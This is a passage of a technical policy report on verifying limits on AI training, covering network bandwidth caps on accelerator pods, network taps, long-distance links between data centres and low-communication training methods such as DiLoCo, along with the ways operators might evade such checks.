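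Switch settings can reveal more than the cabling does. On a shared site, they may show how many accelerators each customer has, and frequent updates could show when a customer starts a large training run. A detailed network plan would also help a spy or saboteur find the most important switches. Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published general descriptions of their networks, but giving a rival government a list of every port would disclose far more.

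Nuclear inspectors also have to protect sensitive information. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may ask only for the minimum design information it needs, and a state can require inspectors to examine especially sensitive documents on the state's premises. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* reports that the Hexapartite Safeguards Project found limited unannounced access effective while minimising the risk of revealing sensitive information. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that any inspections be limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets.

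Cryptography could further limit what inspectors learn. Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, in which one party hands over a complete set of encrypted records and later reveals only selected entries. That party cannot change the other entries in the meantime without detection. For a network, the operator would encrypt a separate entry for every port before the visit. Inspectors would choose 300 ports on the data centre floor, the operator would reveal those entries, and the inspectors would trace the cables to check whether they matched the entries.

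Inspectors can test a claim such as "no cable leaves its pod" one cable at a time, without seeing the full wiring plan. They need more information to calculate a bound on the capacity of a site with slow links between its pods. The operator would have to disclose at least the size of each pod and the total data rate between pods, and inspectors would need to check enough ports to trust those figures.

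## Can a large site be wired to serve users but not to train?

Inspectors who find slow links between pods have to work out how much training those links still allow. An agreement could avoid this by capping the speed of the links in advance, at a level high enough to carry users' questions and answers but too low for the traffic of a large training run. The site could keep earning money, and inspectors would only have to check the size of the pods and the speed of the links leaving them.

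### Text is tiny beside gradients

Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A 1,000-token answer takes up about 2 KB. The gradients that each copy of the model sends in a single training step take up about 810 GB.

Scher and Thiergart convert these sizes into data rates for a pod of 128 H100s. Meta reported that 16 accelerators running the model could read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. At the same speed per accelerator, a pod would need:

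(128 / 16) × 5,000 tokens/s × 17 bits = 680,000 bit/s = 85 KB/s

Models generate text more slowly than they process it. The same 16 accelerators generated about 1,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 would send out 17 KB/s. Exchanging gradients during training needs 131 GB/s in each direction, about 1.5 million times the rate for input text.

The inference figure is rough. A pod of 128 accelerators may process more text per accelerator than a group of 16, and Scher and Thiergart found little public data on large inference clusters. But 17 bits per token is more than necessary, and they expect compression could bring it below one bit. Neither error changes the conclusion when the gap is 1.5 million. However, most of that gap disappears once an agreement has to allow for better training methods.

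### From the Fixed Set to a cap of 1 Mbit/s

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND introduced the Fixed Set, which builds the restriction into the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take three to five years, because operators would have to replace their hardware. They propose putting the restriction into the networking equipment of existing sites instead, and think that could be ready in one or two years. Each pod would have a device with a physical switch that allows either a very low data rate, such as 1 Mbit/s, or a normal one, such as 400 Gbit/s. A camera could record the switch's position, and nobody would have to inspect code, data or weights.

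Scher and Thiergart arrive at 1 Mbit/s by assuming that a determined operator would use much better methods than standard data parallelism. Experiments with small models had produced good results when separate groups exchanged updates only once every 125 to 500 steps. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the results during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They therefore allow for exchanges that are 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, a 10,000-fold reduction in total, though they admit that multiplying the two figures is imprecise. A pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

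| Traffic of a pod of 128 H100s | Data rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s |
| Reading users' text | 85 KB/s |
| **Proposed cap (1 Mbit/s)** | **125 KB/s** |
| Training with the 10,000-fold allowance | 13.1 MB/s |
| Standard training | 131 GB/s |

The cap is about a hundredth of what the improved training method would need, so training would take about a hundred times as long. But the cap is only 1.5 times what serving users needs, because allowing for better training methods used up most of the original gap between training and serving. An operator whose accelerators served text twice as fast would exceed the cap unless it compressed the tokens.

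Under the cap, the example site's 128 pods could together perform about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training in 100 days, using the full allowance and Llama's batch size. A single pod working alone could perform 4.4 × 10²³ in the same time. Linking the pods would therefore gain the operator little, and a stricter cap would hardly reduce the site's capacity further. But with batches eight times as large, like those of Trinity Large, the linked pods could reach about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that the larger batches and the low-communication methods worked well together.

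### Checking pipeline parallelism

An operator might instead use pipeline parallelism between the pods, so that they exchange activations rather than the whole model's gradients. With Llama's dimensions, the activations and their gradients for one token amount to about 31,000 times as much data as the token itself, a much smaller ratio than 1.5 million.

Scher and Thiergart test this with an operator who claims to run inference on 128 pods but is actually training a single model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one section in each pod. They suppose that the operator has designed the model to send as little as possible, with only 5,000 activations per token at 16 bits each. The cap then allows:

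(125,000 bytes/s) / (5,000 × 2 bytes) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even if compression and other techniques raised the site's training throughput a hundredfold, it would process only 1,250 tokens per second. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million per second, roughly 2,000 times as many.

That comparison exaggerates the effect on computation, because each token takes far more arithmetic in such a deep model. If every pod held as many weights as Llama, the model would have about 52 trillion weights. At 1,250 tokens per second, the site would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, which is more than the 10²⁴ limit discussed earlier and several times what a single pod could do. But the model would have trained on only 11 billion tokens, compared with 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would probably be very poor for the computation used. The cap makes this kind of training unattractive,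 but the operator could still break a rule based only on FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart also mention restricting the direction of traffic between pods. In inference, activations pass forward through the layers, and no gradients come back. If a model were too large for one pod, an agreement could allow activations to flow from the pods with early layers to those with later ones but block large transfers the other way. This would probably need custom equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

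### Seventy-five days to load a model

A pod has to receive the model before it can serve users. At 125 KB/s, loading the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch each pod to high speed occasionally, for example every 48 hours.

The operator could misuse these periods to combine training results from different pods. At the speed of Meta's run, each pod would complete about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, far more than the 500 or so between exchanges in the experiments that support the allowance. Combining results so rarely might work badly, but Scher and Thiergart leave the design of the exception to future work.

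A better exception would let large transfers into a pod but not out of it. Loading a model is a one-way transfer, as *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) points out, whereas pods that train together have to send updates as well as receive them. The paper also suggests that the operator could first load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust. The server would pass the model to the pod after a check that the agreement permits it.

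Developers already have a reason to restrict outgoing data, since stealing a model's weights means getting hundreds of gigabytes out of the building. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures for models at its third safety level, ASL-3. But limits against theft usually apply to a whole data centre, and they have to slow transfers more. If sending 810 GB took ten hours, that might be enough to discourage training across pods, but a thief could easily wait that long.

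### The 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real accelerators. Scher supervised their project, so the test isn't an independent check of the original proposal. They rented two servers from Microsoft Azure, each with two Nvidia A100s, and connected them with a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Software on each server counted the data passing over the link and reported the totals every 15 seconds.

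For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and a small mixture-of-experts model, spreading each run over both servers. For inference, they used Llama 2 70B to answer questions, Stable Diffusion XL to make images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 to make five-second videos. Finally, they tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps, here 500, before the servers combine their results.

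| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training, both models | 2–3 GB/s, almost constant |
| Training with DiLoCo | Almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Answering questions in text | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating videos | Below 1 MB/s, with longer pauses between bursts |

Training used more than 100,000 times as much of the link's capacity as text inference did. DiLoCo cut the total traffic of a training run about a hundredfold, from over 10 TB to around 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin still detected the run with alerts for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and for more than 2 GB in an hour. Loading a model for inference also exceeded the 1 MB/s threshold. They conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop the standard training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

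DiLoCo was easy to catch partly because the servers sent all their updates at once. If an operator spread the same 100 GB evenly over about 50 hours, the traffic would stay just below the thresholds for both alerts. Whether that helps depends on how well the training method tolerates late updates. Spreading out the traffic becomes less useful as models grow, because at 2 GB an hour, a single uncompressed exchange for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 17 days.

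The monitoring also had gaps. An operator could avoid the first alert, though not the second, by sending short bursts between the 15-second readings. The software covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so it would have missed traffic on a separate management network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the limits mostly by looking at graphs of their own tests.

The most serious weakness is that the inspected party would run the monitoring software on its own servers and could change the numbers. The paper describes this version as "trivially spoofable" and unsuitable for production use. It could still be useful to a company that wanted to make a voluntary promise, since the paper estimates that installing it would take engineers only a couple of weeks of work. An agreement between rival governments would need equipment that the operator cannot secretly reprogram.

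Results from four accelerators are also weak evidence about a site with hundreds of thousands. Each model fitted on one or two accelerators, and the text model ran on a single server, so almost nothing but the text itself could pass between the servers during text inference. The experiment confirms the difference between gradients and tokens, but did not test inference that spreads a single model over dozens of accelerators.

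### Caps in hardware, and taps

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo Design, a hardware company, built a prototype that depends less on the operator's servers. It limits the data rate of each tray, one of the drawers of accelerators in a rack, using DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. Because the card applies the limit, changing the software on the server's main processor would not be enough to remove it. They mention the prototype in a single sentence and give no measured rates, so their report shows that the equipment can be built but not how well it would resist an attack. The limit would also depend on who controls the card's software. And a card can only slow traffic that passes through it. In racks like Nvidia's NVL72, the trays also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so the limit would have to treat the rack as one pod or restrict those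 links separately.

Amodo is also working on network taps, which copy the traffic on a link for later checking. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, describes a tap that records the time and header of each message. It also records a digital fingerprint of the message's contents, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The operator keeps the contents, and inspectors can later demand any original message and check it against its fingerprint.

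A tap provides evidence of what the accelerators did, whereas a cap only limits how much data they could exchange. Inspectors could have a sample of users' recorded questions rerun on a secure computer and compare the results with the recorded answers. This could reveal that the operator was using a forbidden model, which a cap cannot do because two models may produce the same amount of text. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that governments will need this much detail. An agreement might allow only approved models or forbid certain uses of them, and knowing how much computing went into training or inference would not show whether an operator had complied.

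However, taps need far more supporting infrastructure than caps. Someone has to store the messages, build a secure place to run the checks, and protect users' data from the inspectors. A cap needs none of this, and the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. A cap also takes effect during the forbidden run, while a tap may only produce evidence afterwards.

Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the fast links inside would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably have to start with random samples. Optical fibre is fairly easy to tap because a splitter can divert part of the light. Copper cables, which are common inside racks, need active electronics that capture the signal and send it on. Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture these electronics would take at least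 a year.

Taps may take longer to develop than caps. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, reports Amodo's own assessment of 17 areas of engineering work needed to check AI workloads with taps. Amodo lists four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

Both approaches fail if accelerators can communicate by another route. Servers might use a hidden radio link, or signal to each other through changes in heat, sound or power draw. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, concludes that enclosures and jammers could hold such channels to around kilobits per second. That rate would be about a thousandth of the proposed cap. The paper also concludes that the cost of making the components is not an obstacle, but the enclosures and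 jammers would themselves need regular inspection.

### How much data does serving users need now?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also made an estimate for modern equipment, and it fits poorly with their own limit. They take DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and assume a group of 72 accelerators that each process 10,000 tokens per second, about the most that current hardware achieves. At two bytes per token, users' text alone would need:

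72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s

That is more than eleven times the cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 and exceeds the experiment's hard limit of 1 MB/s. Raising the cap to 1.44 MB/s would weaken it considerably, because Llama's training traffic with the 10,000-fold allowance would be only about nine times the cap instead of a hundred.

If tokens were compressed to one bit each, the same group would need only 90 KB/s, which fits under the original cap. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, governments could securely limit links to an even lower speed, 100 Kbit/s, with a year of preparation. At that speed, the pod of 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example would have about 2.5 bits for each token it read. Operators would need to run the compression on both sides of the slow link and keep it working as their models changed.

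Images are harder to accommodate than text. In the experiment, the bursts of 700 KB/s came from a server with two accelerators making one image every two seconds. At the same rate per accelerator, a pod of 128 could burst to about 45 MB/s, more than three times the rate that Scher and Thiergart would consider enough for low-communication training. Bursts from different servers would partly even out, and image compression would help, but a cap suitable for text would still be too low. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see their results as easing the worry about images and video, which is right for the small server they used but not for a large pod under the same limit.

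Scher and Thiergart foresaw this problem. They suggest reserving most pods for text and more closely monitoring those that generate images or video. The cap could also differ by direction, so that users could send images but receive only text.

### Inference that needs a fast network

A model that is serving users must not be split across the slow links. This is easy to arrange when the model is small enough to fit in one server. In a guide to building AI servers with Lenovo, Cisco describes servers with four mid-range accelerators each, which suit models of this size. Cisco calls the network cards for traffic between accelerators optional if the servers are only for inference, but recommends at least 200 Gbit/s per accelerator for training.

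The largest companies work differently. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all use expert parallelism across many accelerators in production, and they run the two phases of inference on separate accelerators. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the user's whole text at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In the second, decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the speed depends more on how fast the accelerators can read their memory. Separating the phases lets the operator adjust the number of accelerators for each one independently.

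The prefill accelerators then have to send the key-value cache, which holds their intermediate results for the whole text, to the accelerators that write the answer. The cache is far larger than the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model's dimensions imply about 0.5 MB per token at 16 bits, so a 10,000-token text needs a cache of about 5 GB. Sending it over a 1 Mbit/s link would take more than 11 hours. DeepSeek-R1's cache is smaller, at roughly 70 KB per token, but sending it would still take over an hour and a half.

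Both phases, and all of a model's experts, therefore have to be in the same pod, so a fast network joining a few dozen or even a few hundred accelerators does not prove that a site is used for training. An agreement also has to allow pods large enough for the largest permitted model, and larger pods can train larger models on their own.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* sets out a 2026 design for such pods. Each pod would have just enough equipment to serve models up to a fixed size reasonably efficiently. For a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Lucid estimates at 6 trillion weights, the pod would be one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. Together, these are about as fast as 180 H100s. At 40% utilisation, one rack could perform roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days without sending anything over the slow link.

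Lucid's design restricts memory and storage as well as the network, and those limits may matter just as much for training inside a pod. The rack would have 30.5 TB of fast memory, of which 13.5 TB is the accelerators' own high-speed memory. A model with 6 trillion weights takes 12 TB at 16 bits, so it fits. Training it in the usual way with AdamW would need about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer data, or 96 TB. The operator could train a smaller model in the rack, but could not easily train one as large as the model it serves.

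Other uses might also need more bandwidth than the experiment suggests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test systems that store key-value caches for reuse and may move them between servers. They also left out developers' own experiments, which take up much of their computing time, and scientific work such as weather simulation. An operator that needed fast links for any of these would have to ask for an exception.

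### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

A slow network is poor evidence that a site isn't training models if the training consists mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a program. A grader scores the rollouts, and a training step then changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the rollouts is ordinary inference and can account for most of the computation, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as a weakness of interconnect limits.

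Suppose the pods at a capped site secretly produced rollouts for a model that the operator was training elsewhere. The rollouts would leave the pods as text and take up no more of the link than answers to users. Getting updated weights into the pods would be harder, because a complete copy of Llama would take 75 days at 125 KB/s. But if the exception for loading models let the operator load new weights every 48 hours, each pod would receive 50 versions in 100 days. Allowing large transfers only into the pods would not prevent this, since the weights travel in that direction. The operator would lose some efficiency because the rollouts would come from slightly outdated versions of the model.

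To close this gap, an agreement would have to limit how often operators change a model, or have someone check each new version before it enters a pod. Operators have legitimate reasons to update their models, so inspectors could not treat every new version as a sign of forbidden training.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the traffic in another way. The developer leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Llama has matrices of 16,384 by 16,384, or about 268 million weights. LoRA can represent the change to such a matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, each with 16,384 by 16 weights. Together they have about 524,000 weights, 512 times fewer than the original matrix.

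If the same ratio applied to the whole model, the gradients for each step would shrink from 810 GB to about 1.6 GB. Sending them at 125 KB/s would take three and a half hours per step, so ordinary training would still be extremely slow. But with the 10,000-fold allowance that Scher and Thiergart make for better methods, the required rate would fall from 13.1 MB/s to about 26 KB/s. That is even less than the pod needs for users' text, and so far below the cap that the cap would not slow training at all. The tests behind the allowance did not involve LoRA, whose small updates may be harder to compress further. The calculation is therefore a reason to worry about the margin, but it does not demonstrate a way around the cap.

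The two methods could also work together. An operator using LoRA for reinforcement learning would only have to send the pods the small additions, not the complete model. Each version would be 1.6 GB, so the slow link could carry almost seven updates a day if it carried nothing else, without any special period for loading models.

Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt a finished model, so it threatens a rule against improving existing models more than a rule against creating large new ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether LoRA could work for a model's first long training run, and whether reinforcement learning under a cap could produce large gains in ability. Their evidence supports using interconnect limits against one kind of training, in which separate pods update all the weights of a large model together.

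*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats secret rollouts as a central problem and suggests combining limits on communication with other measures. Governments could require operators to prove that more than 95% of their computation went into declared work, leaving less than 5% for secret rollouts. They could also require operators to erase their servers' memory every few minutes, before a new version of a model could finish loading. The post estimates that such measures could probably gain at least a year if introduced early enough.

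Frequent erasure is currently far from practical. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of a method in which a server fills its memory with numbers that the inspector can check, leaving no room for anything else. From these tests, it estimates that erasing a tray of GB200 accelerators would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. With the disks included, erasing a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

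## Can several sites train one model over fast long-distance links?

If a fast enough fibre link joins two sites, accelerators at both can work on the same training step, so a capacity bound based on one site alone is too low. In standard (synchronous) training, the copies of the model wait for one another's gradients at every step, but they can be in different cities if the wait is short.

### What the largest developers say they do

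Google was already training its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes that summarises the company's report on those models. Each pod of TPU v4 chips held a complete copy of the model. Google used data parallelism between pods, so the long-distance links mainly had to carry gradients.

Google's clusters of more than a million TPUs can now span several sites, according to Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*. Google can also connect up to 960,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips across sites, compared with 80,000 in one data centre. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, explain that data is far easier to move than electricity. Google therefore builds where it can get power and spreads AI work across its campuses.

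Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network between the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says of AI training that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". But Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, adds that nobody had really needed to train across regions until then. The network also lets Microsoft assign different work to different sites, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which need less communication.

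OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough computing power, its chief system architect says in an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*. The quoted passage doesn't give the distance between the clusters. OpenAI's 2026 account of the networks at Abilene and Fairwater doesn't mention a training run that used both.

Meta has published the largest capacities. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pbit/s (16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s) as an example of the capacity between two of the company's data centre regions. Sunkad and Baldonado mention additional backbone networks for longer distances, and Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometres apart.

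Gemini is the clearest example here of a frontier model trained synchronously across sites. The evidence for the other companies mostly shows what their networks can do, but a capacity bound measures that too.

### An 83 km link and Llama's gradients

WhiteFiber, a company that rents out accelerators, has joined two data centres 83 km apart. In *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, Haim reports a capacity of 136 Tbit/s and a round-trip delay of 0.9 ms. Light in glass fibre needs about 0.83 ms to travel there and back, so the equipment adds very little delay.

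Training Llama 3.1 405B requires about 1 Tbit/s in each direction to exchange gradients between pods. Two whole sites would need no more than this at the same batch size and step time, if each site first adds up the gradients from its own copies of the model and sends only the total. The 810 GB of gradients would cross the 136 Tbit/s link in about 0.05 seconds, or 0.1 seconds if that capacity counts both directions together. Both times are below 2% of Llama's 6.2-second training step.

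The round-trip delay between sites hardly matters when they exchange gradients only once per step. It would slow tensor parallelism much more, so an operator would normally keep tensor parallelism inside each site.

These figures come from Haim, who works for DriveNets, the company that made the network equipment. Haim reports that training across the two sites ran at close to its single-site speed. However, the comparison used one rack of accelerators at each site (DriveNets, 2026), so it shows little about how thousands of accelerators would perform. DriveNets also gave a lower capacity, 111.2 Tbit/s, in its July announcement.

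Internet2, which runs a network for American universities and research institutions, is a better source for the link speed. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* gives the speed of Internet2's link as 57.6 Tbit/s over 300 km, using a single pair of fibres. Internet2 planned to join five sites over 3,400 km, with a total capacity of 138 Tbit/s. It built the link, so this is not an independent test either, but it does not sell switches. Even if the 57.6 Tbit/s covers both directions, sending Llama's gradients would take only 0.23 seconds.

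Two vendors, Nvidia and Oracle, trained a model across data centres about 1,000 km apart and reported more than 96% of ideal scaling, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. Their software combined gradients inside each data centre before sending them to the other in chunks.

### Twenty-three sites and 10 gigawatts

Sevilla and Troynikov described a much larger design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). It would put a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each have roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and connect the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Together, the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million accelerators.

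The model would have 72 trillion weights, with 4 trillion active for each token. Training it would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 days at 30% utilisation. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens in about 4.8 seconds.

Each site would calculate gradients for its share of the batch. The sites would then pass partial sums around the ring in both directions until all of them had the total. Each link would have to carry about one complete gradient in each direction:

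72 trillion weights × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 Pbit

At 6 Pbit/s, this takes about 190 ms. Light takes another 24 ms to travel around the ring, and the switches add less than 1 ms. The total is about 220 ms, or less than 5% of the step. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computation, it would lengthen a 100-day run by no more than five days.

The result depends heavily on the assumed batch size, an extrapolation to about eight times the largest that Arcee AI used for Trinity Large. If the largest useful batch were only 110 million tokens, a step would last 0.48 seconds, and a 220 ms exchange that didn't overlap with computation would add almost half to the training time. More bandwidth could remove most of this delay, but not the 24 ms that light takes to travel around the ring.

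The assumed bandwidth is better supported. Epoch AI assumes 51.2 Tbit/s per fibre pair and about 120 pairs between neighbouring sites, or about 6 Pbit/s in total. Internet2 has achieved slightly more per pair over 300 km, which is farther than the roughly 210 km that would separate neighbouring sites in the ring on average. Meta's example capacities between regions are also well above 6 Pbit/s.

The network would cost an estimated $410 million, with $290 million for installing fibre and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. But the estimate does not list optical transceivers. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 Gbit/s each. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. This would raise the network's cost to about $3.9 billion, still less than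 2% of the combined cost of the data centres and servers.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links bring more failures, more complicated software and extra permits. A government or company trying to hide a training run would have other reasons to spread it across several sites.

An inspector who examined only the smallest of the 23 sites would calculate a capacity bound of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All 23 sites together could perform a training run 35 times as large.

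### What inspectors would have to add

Inspectors can calculate a bound for several sites as they would for one, once the graph includes the links between them. Adding those links requires evidence from outside the accelerator halls.

Inspectors would have to find every fibre that enters or leaves the site. There are far fewer of these than of the cables inside. Even a site in Epoch AI's design would have only about 240 pairs for the ring, so inspectors could check all of them instead of a sample. But missing one would matter more than missing a cable inside, since Internet2's single pair has dozens of times the capacity needed for Llama's gradients. Inspectors also couldn't treat a lack of recent digging as evidence that a site is isolated, because Microsoft built part of its network from fibre it had bought years earlier.

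**Transceivers and switches.** How much data a pair of fibres can carry depends on the equipment at each end. One pair might carry a single 800 Gbit/s signal or 64 of them in different colours of light, so a fibre count alone doesn't show capacity. According to StorageReview, WhiteFiber used only part of the available range of colours in its test and planned to use the rest later. Inspectors would therefore need to know both the capacity with the equipment already installed and the capacity the same fibres could reach with more.

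Long links also need switches with unusually large memories, called deep buffers, because data keeps arriving while a congestion warning travels back to the sender. On an 800 Gbit/s link of 300 km, about 300 MB can arrive during one round trip. Meta uses deep-buffer switches for this reason, so finding them would be a useful clue. Meta also encrypts the traffic between these switches, so inspectors could measure how much data passed but not read it.

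A data-centre operator can rent a long-distance connection without owning any fibre outside the building. IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects* reports that the telecoms company KT offers lines of 400 and 800 Gbit/s for uses that include synchronising GPU clusters.

Two sites with 8,192 H100-equivalents each could separately perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. One 800 Gbit/s line between them would carry Llama's gradients in 8.1 seconds, while each training step would need 6.3 seconds of computation. If the transfer and computation overlapped, the sites could together perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period. A second line would let them reach the full 5.6 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would need the telecoms company's records as well as the operator's, because the equipment at the site might not show where a rented line ends or how easily the customer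 could raise its speed.

**Declarations for groups of sites.** Each operator would have to declare the far end of every external link, so inspectors could compare the declarations from both sites. Grouping sites by owner would not be enough, because OpenAI trains models in data centres run by Microsoft and Oracle. If the far end were in a country outside the agreement, inspectors might be unable to check what was there.

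*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that training across sites increases the risk of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect that a country breaking an agreement would spread its training widely, perhaps using groups of about 5,000 chips, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Partly for this reason, they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

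### Limiting the data that leaves a site

An agreement could make a bound for one site meaningful again by limiting how fast data can leave it. Incoming data can stay unlimited because a site that cannot send its gradients quickly cannot contribute much to synchronous training elsewhere. The proposed exception for loading models into capped pods also leaves incoming data unlimited.

The right limit depends on how long the site would take to process a whole batch by itself. Adding other sites shortens the computation, but each step still lasts at least as long as it takes to send one gradient. If sending it takes as long as processing the batch alone, the other sites bring no benefit:

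highest outgoing rate = gradient size / time for the site to process the whole batch

For Llama's gradients and the example site with 16,384 accelerators, this is about 6.5 Tbit divided by 6.3 seconds, or 1 Tbit/s. With batches as large as Trinity Large's, the result falls to about 130 Gbit/s. A site with 5,000 accelerators would need a limit of about 40 Gbit/s at that batch size. Smaller sites need stricter limits because they have more to gain from joining others.

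A limit of 1 Gbit/s would leave a wide margin in all these cases. At the speeds Meta reported for Llama, serving text from all 16,384 accelerators would take only about 17 Mbit/s. The table extends the transfer times that Koley and Singh give for a petabyte (1,000 TB) of data.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send Llama's gradients once | Time to send a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 2 seconds | 0.7 hours |
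| 100 Gbit/s | 65 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 93 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, the operator could still send out a finished model the size of Llama in under two hours, but could not easily back up large datasets elsewhere. A site of this size that only made images could also exceed the limit, needing up to 46 Gbit/s at the burst rate in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. On a site that also runs ordinary cloud services, the limit would have to apply to the accelerator halls alone, and there would have to be no fast route from them through the rest of the site.

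The biggest drawback of this limit would be that operators could no longer combine sites. Google and Microsoft built their inter-site networks partly because single sites couldn't get enough power, and they would now have to find that power in one place. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the American grid take over 55 months to process. Operators would also have a stronger reason to build a few very large campuses, which would be easier to find and inspect but would each have a higher capacity bound.

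Scher and Thiergart allow for low-communication methods that cut training traffic to a ten-thousandth of the usual amount. If training could work with that little traffic, the example site would need a limit of about 100 Mbit/s at Llama's batch size, rather than 1 Gbit/s. That is still about six times what its text answers require, but sending out a petabyte at that rate would take two and a half years.

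## How little communication can large-scale training manage with?

In standard training, two pods that each hold a copy of Llama 3.1 405B have to exchange gradients at about 1 Tbit/s. Low-communication training reduces this traffic by having each group of accelerators train separately for many steps between exchanges. Most current methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

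### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout training:

1. Every group receives a copy of the current weights.
2. Each group trains its copy for H ordinary steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the other groups.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result, called the outer gradient, has one number per weight.
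4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted the average, the new weights would be the average of all the groups' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also adds part of the previous updates. This moves the shared weights further in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

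An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one, but the groups exchange it only once every H steps. The average data rate for each group, in each direction, is:

average data rate = model size in bytes / (compression factor × H × seconds per step)

Take Llama 3.1 405B again, with 810 GB of weights at 16 bits each and 6.2 seconds per step. If the groups exchange updates every 100 steps and send 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the result is:

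810 GB / (4 × 100 × 6.2 s) ≈ 0.33 GB/s ≈ 2.6 Gbit/s

This is 1/400 of the rate for standard training. Like the earlier figure of 131 GB/s, it assumes that a central server does the averaging.

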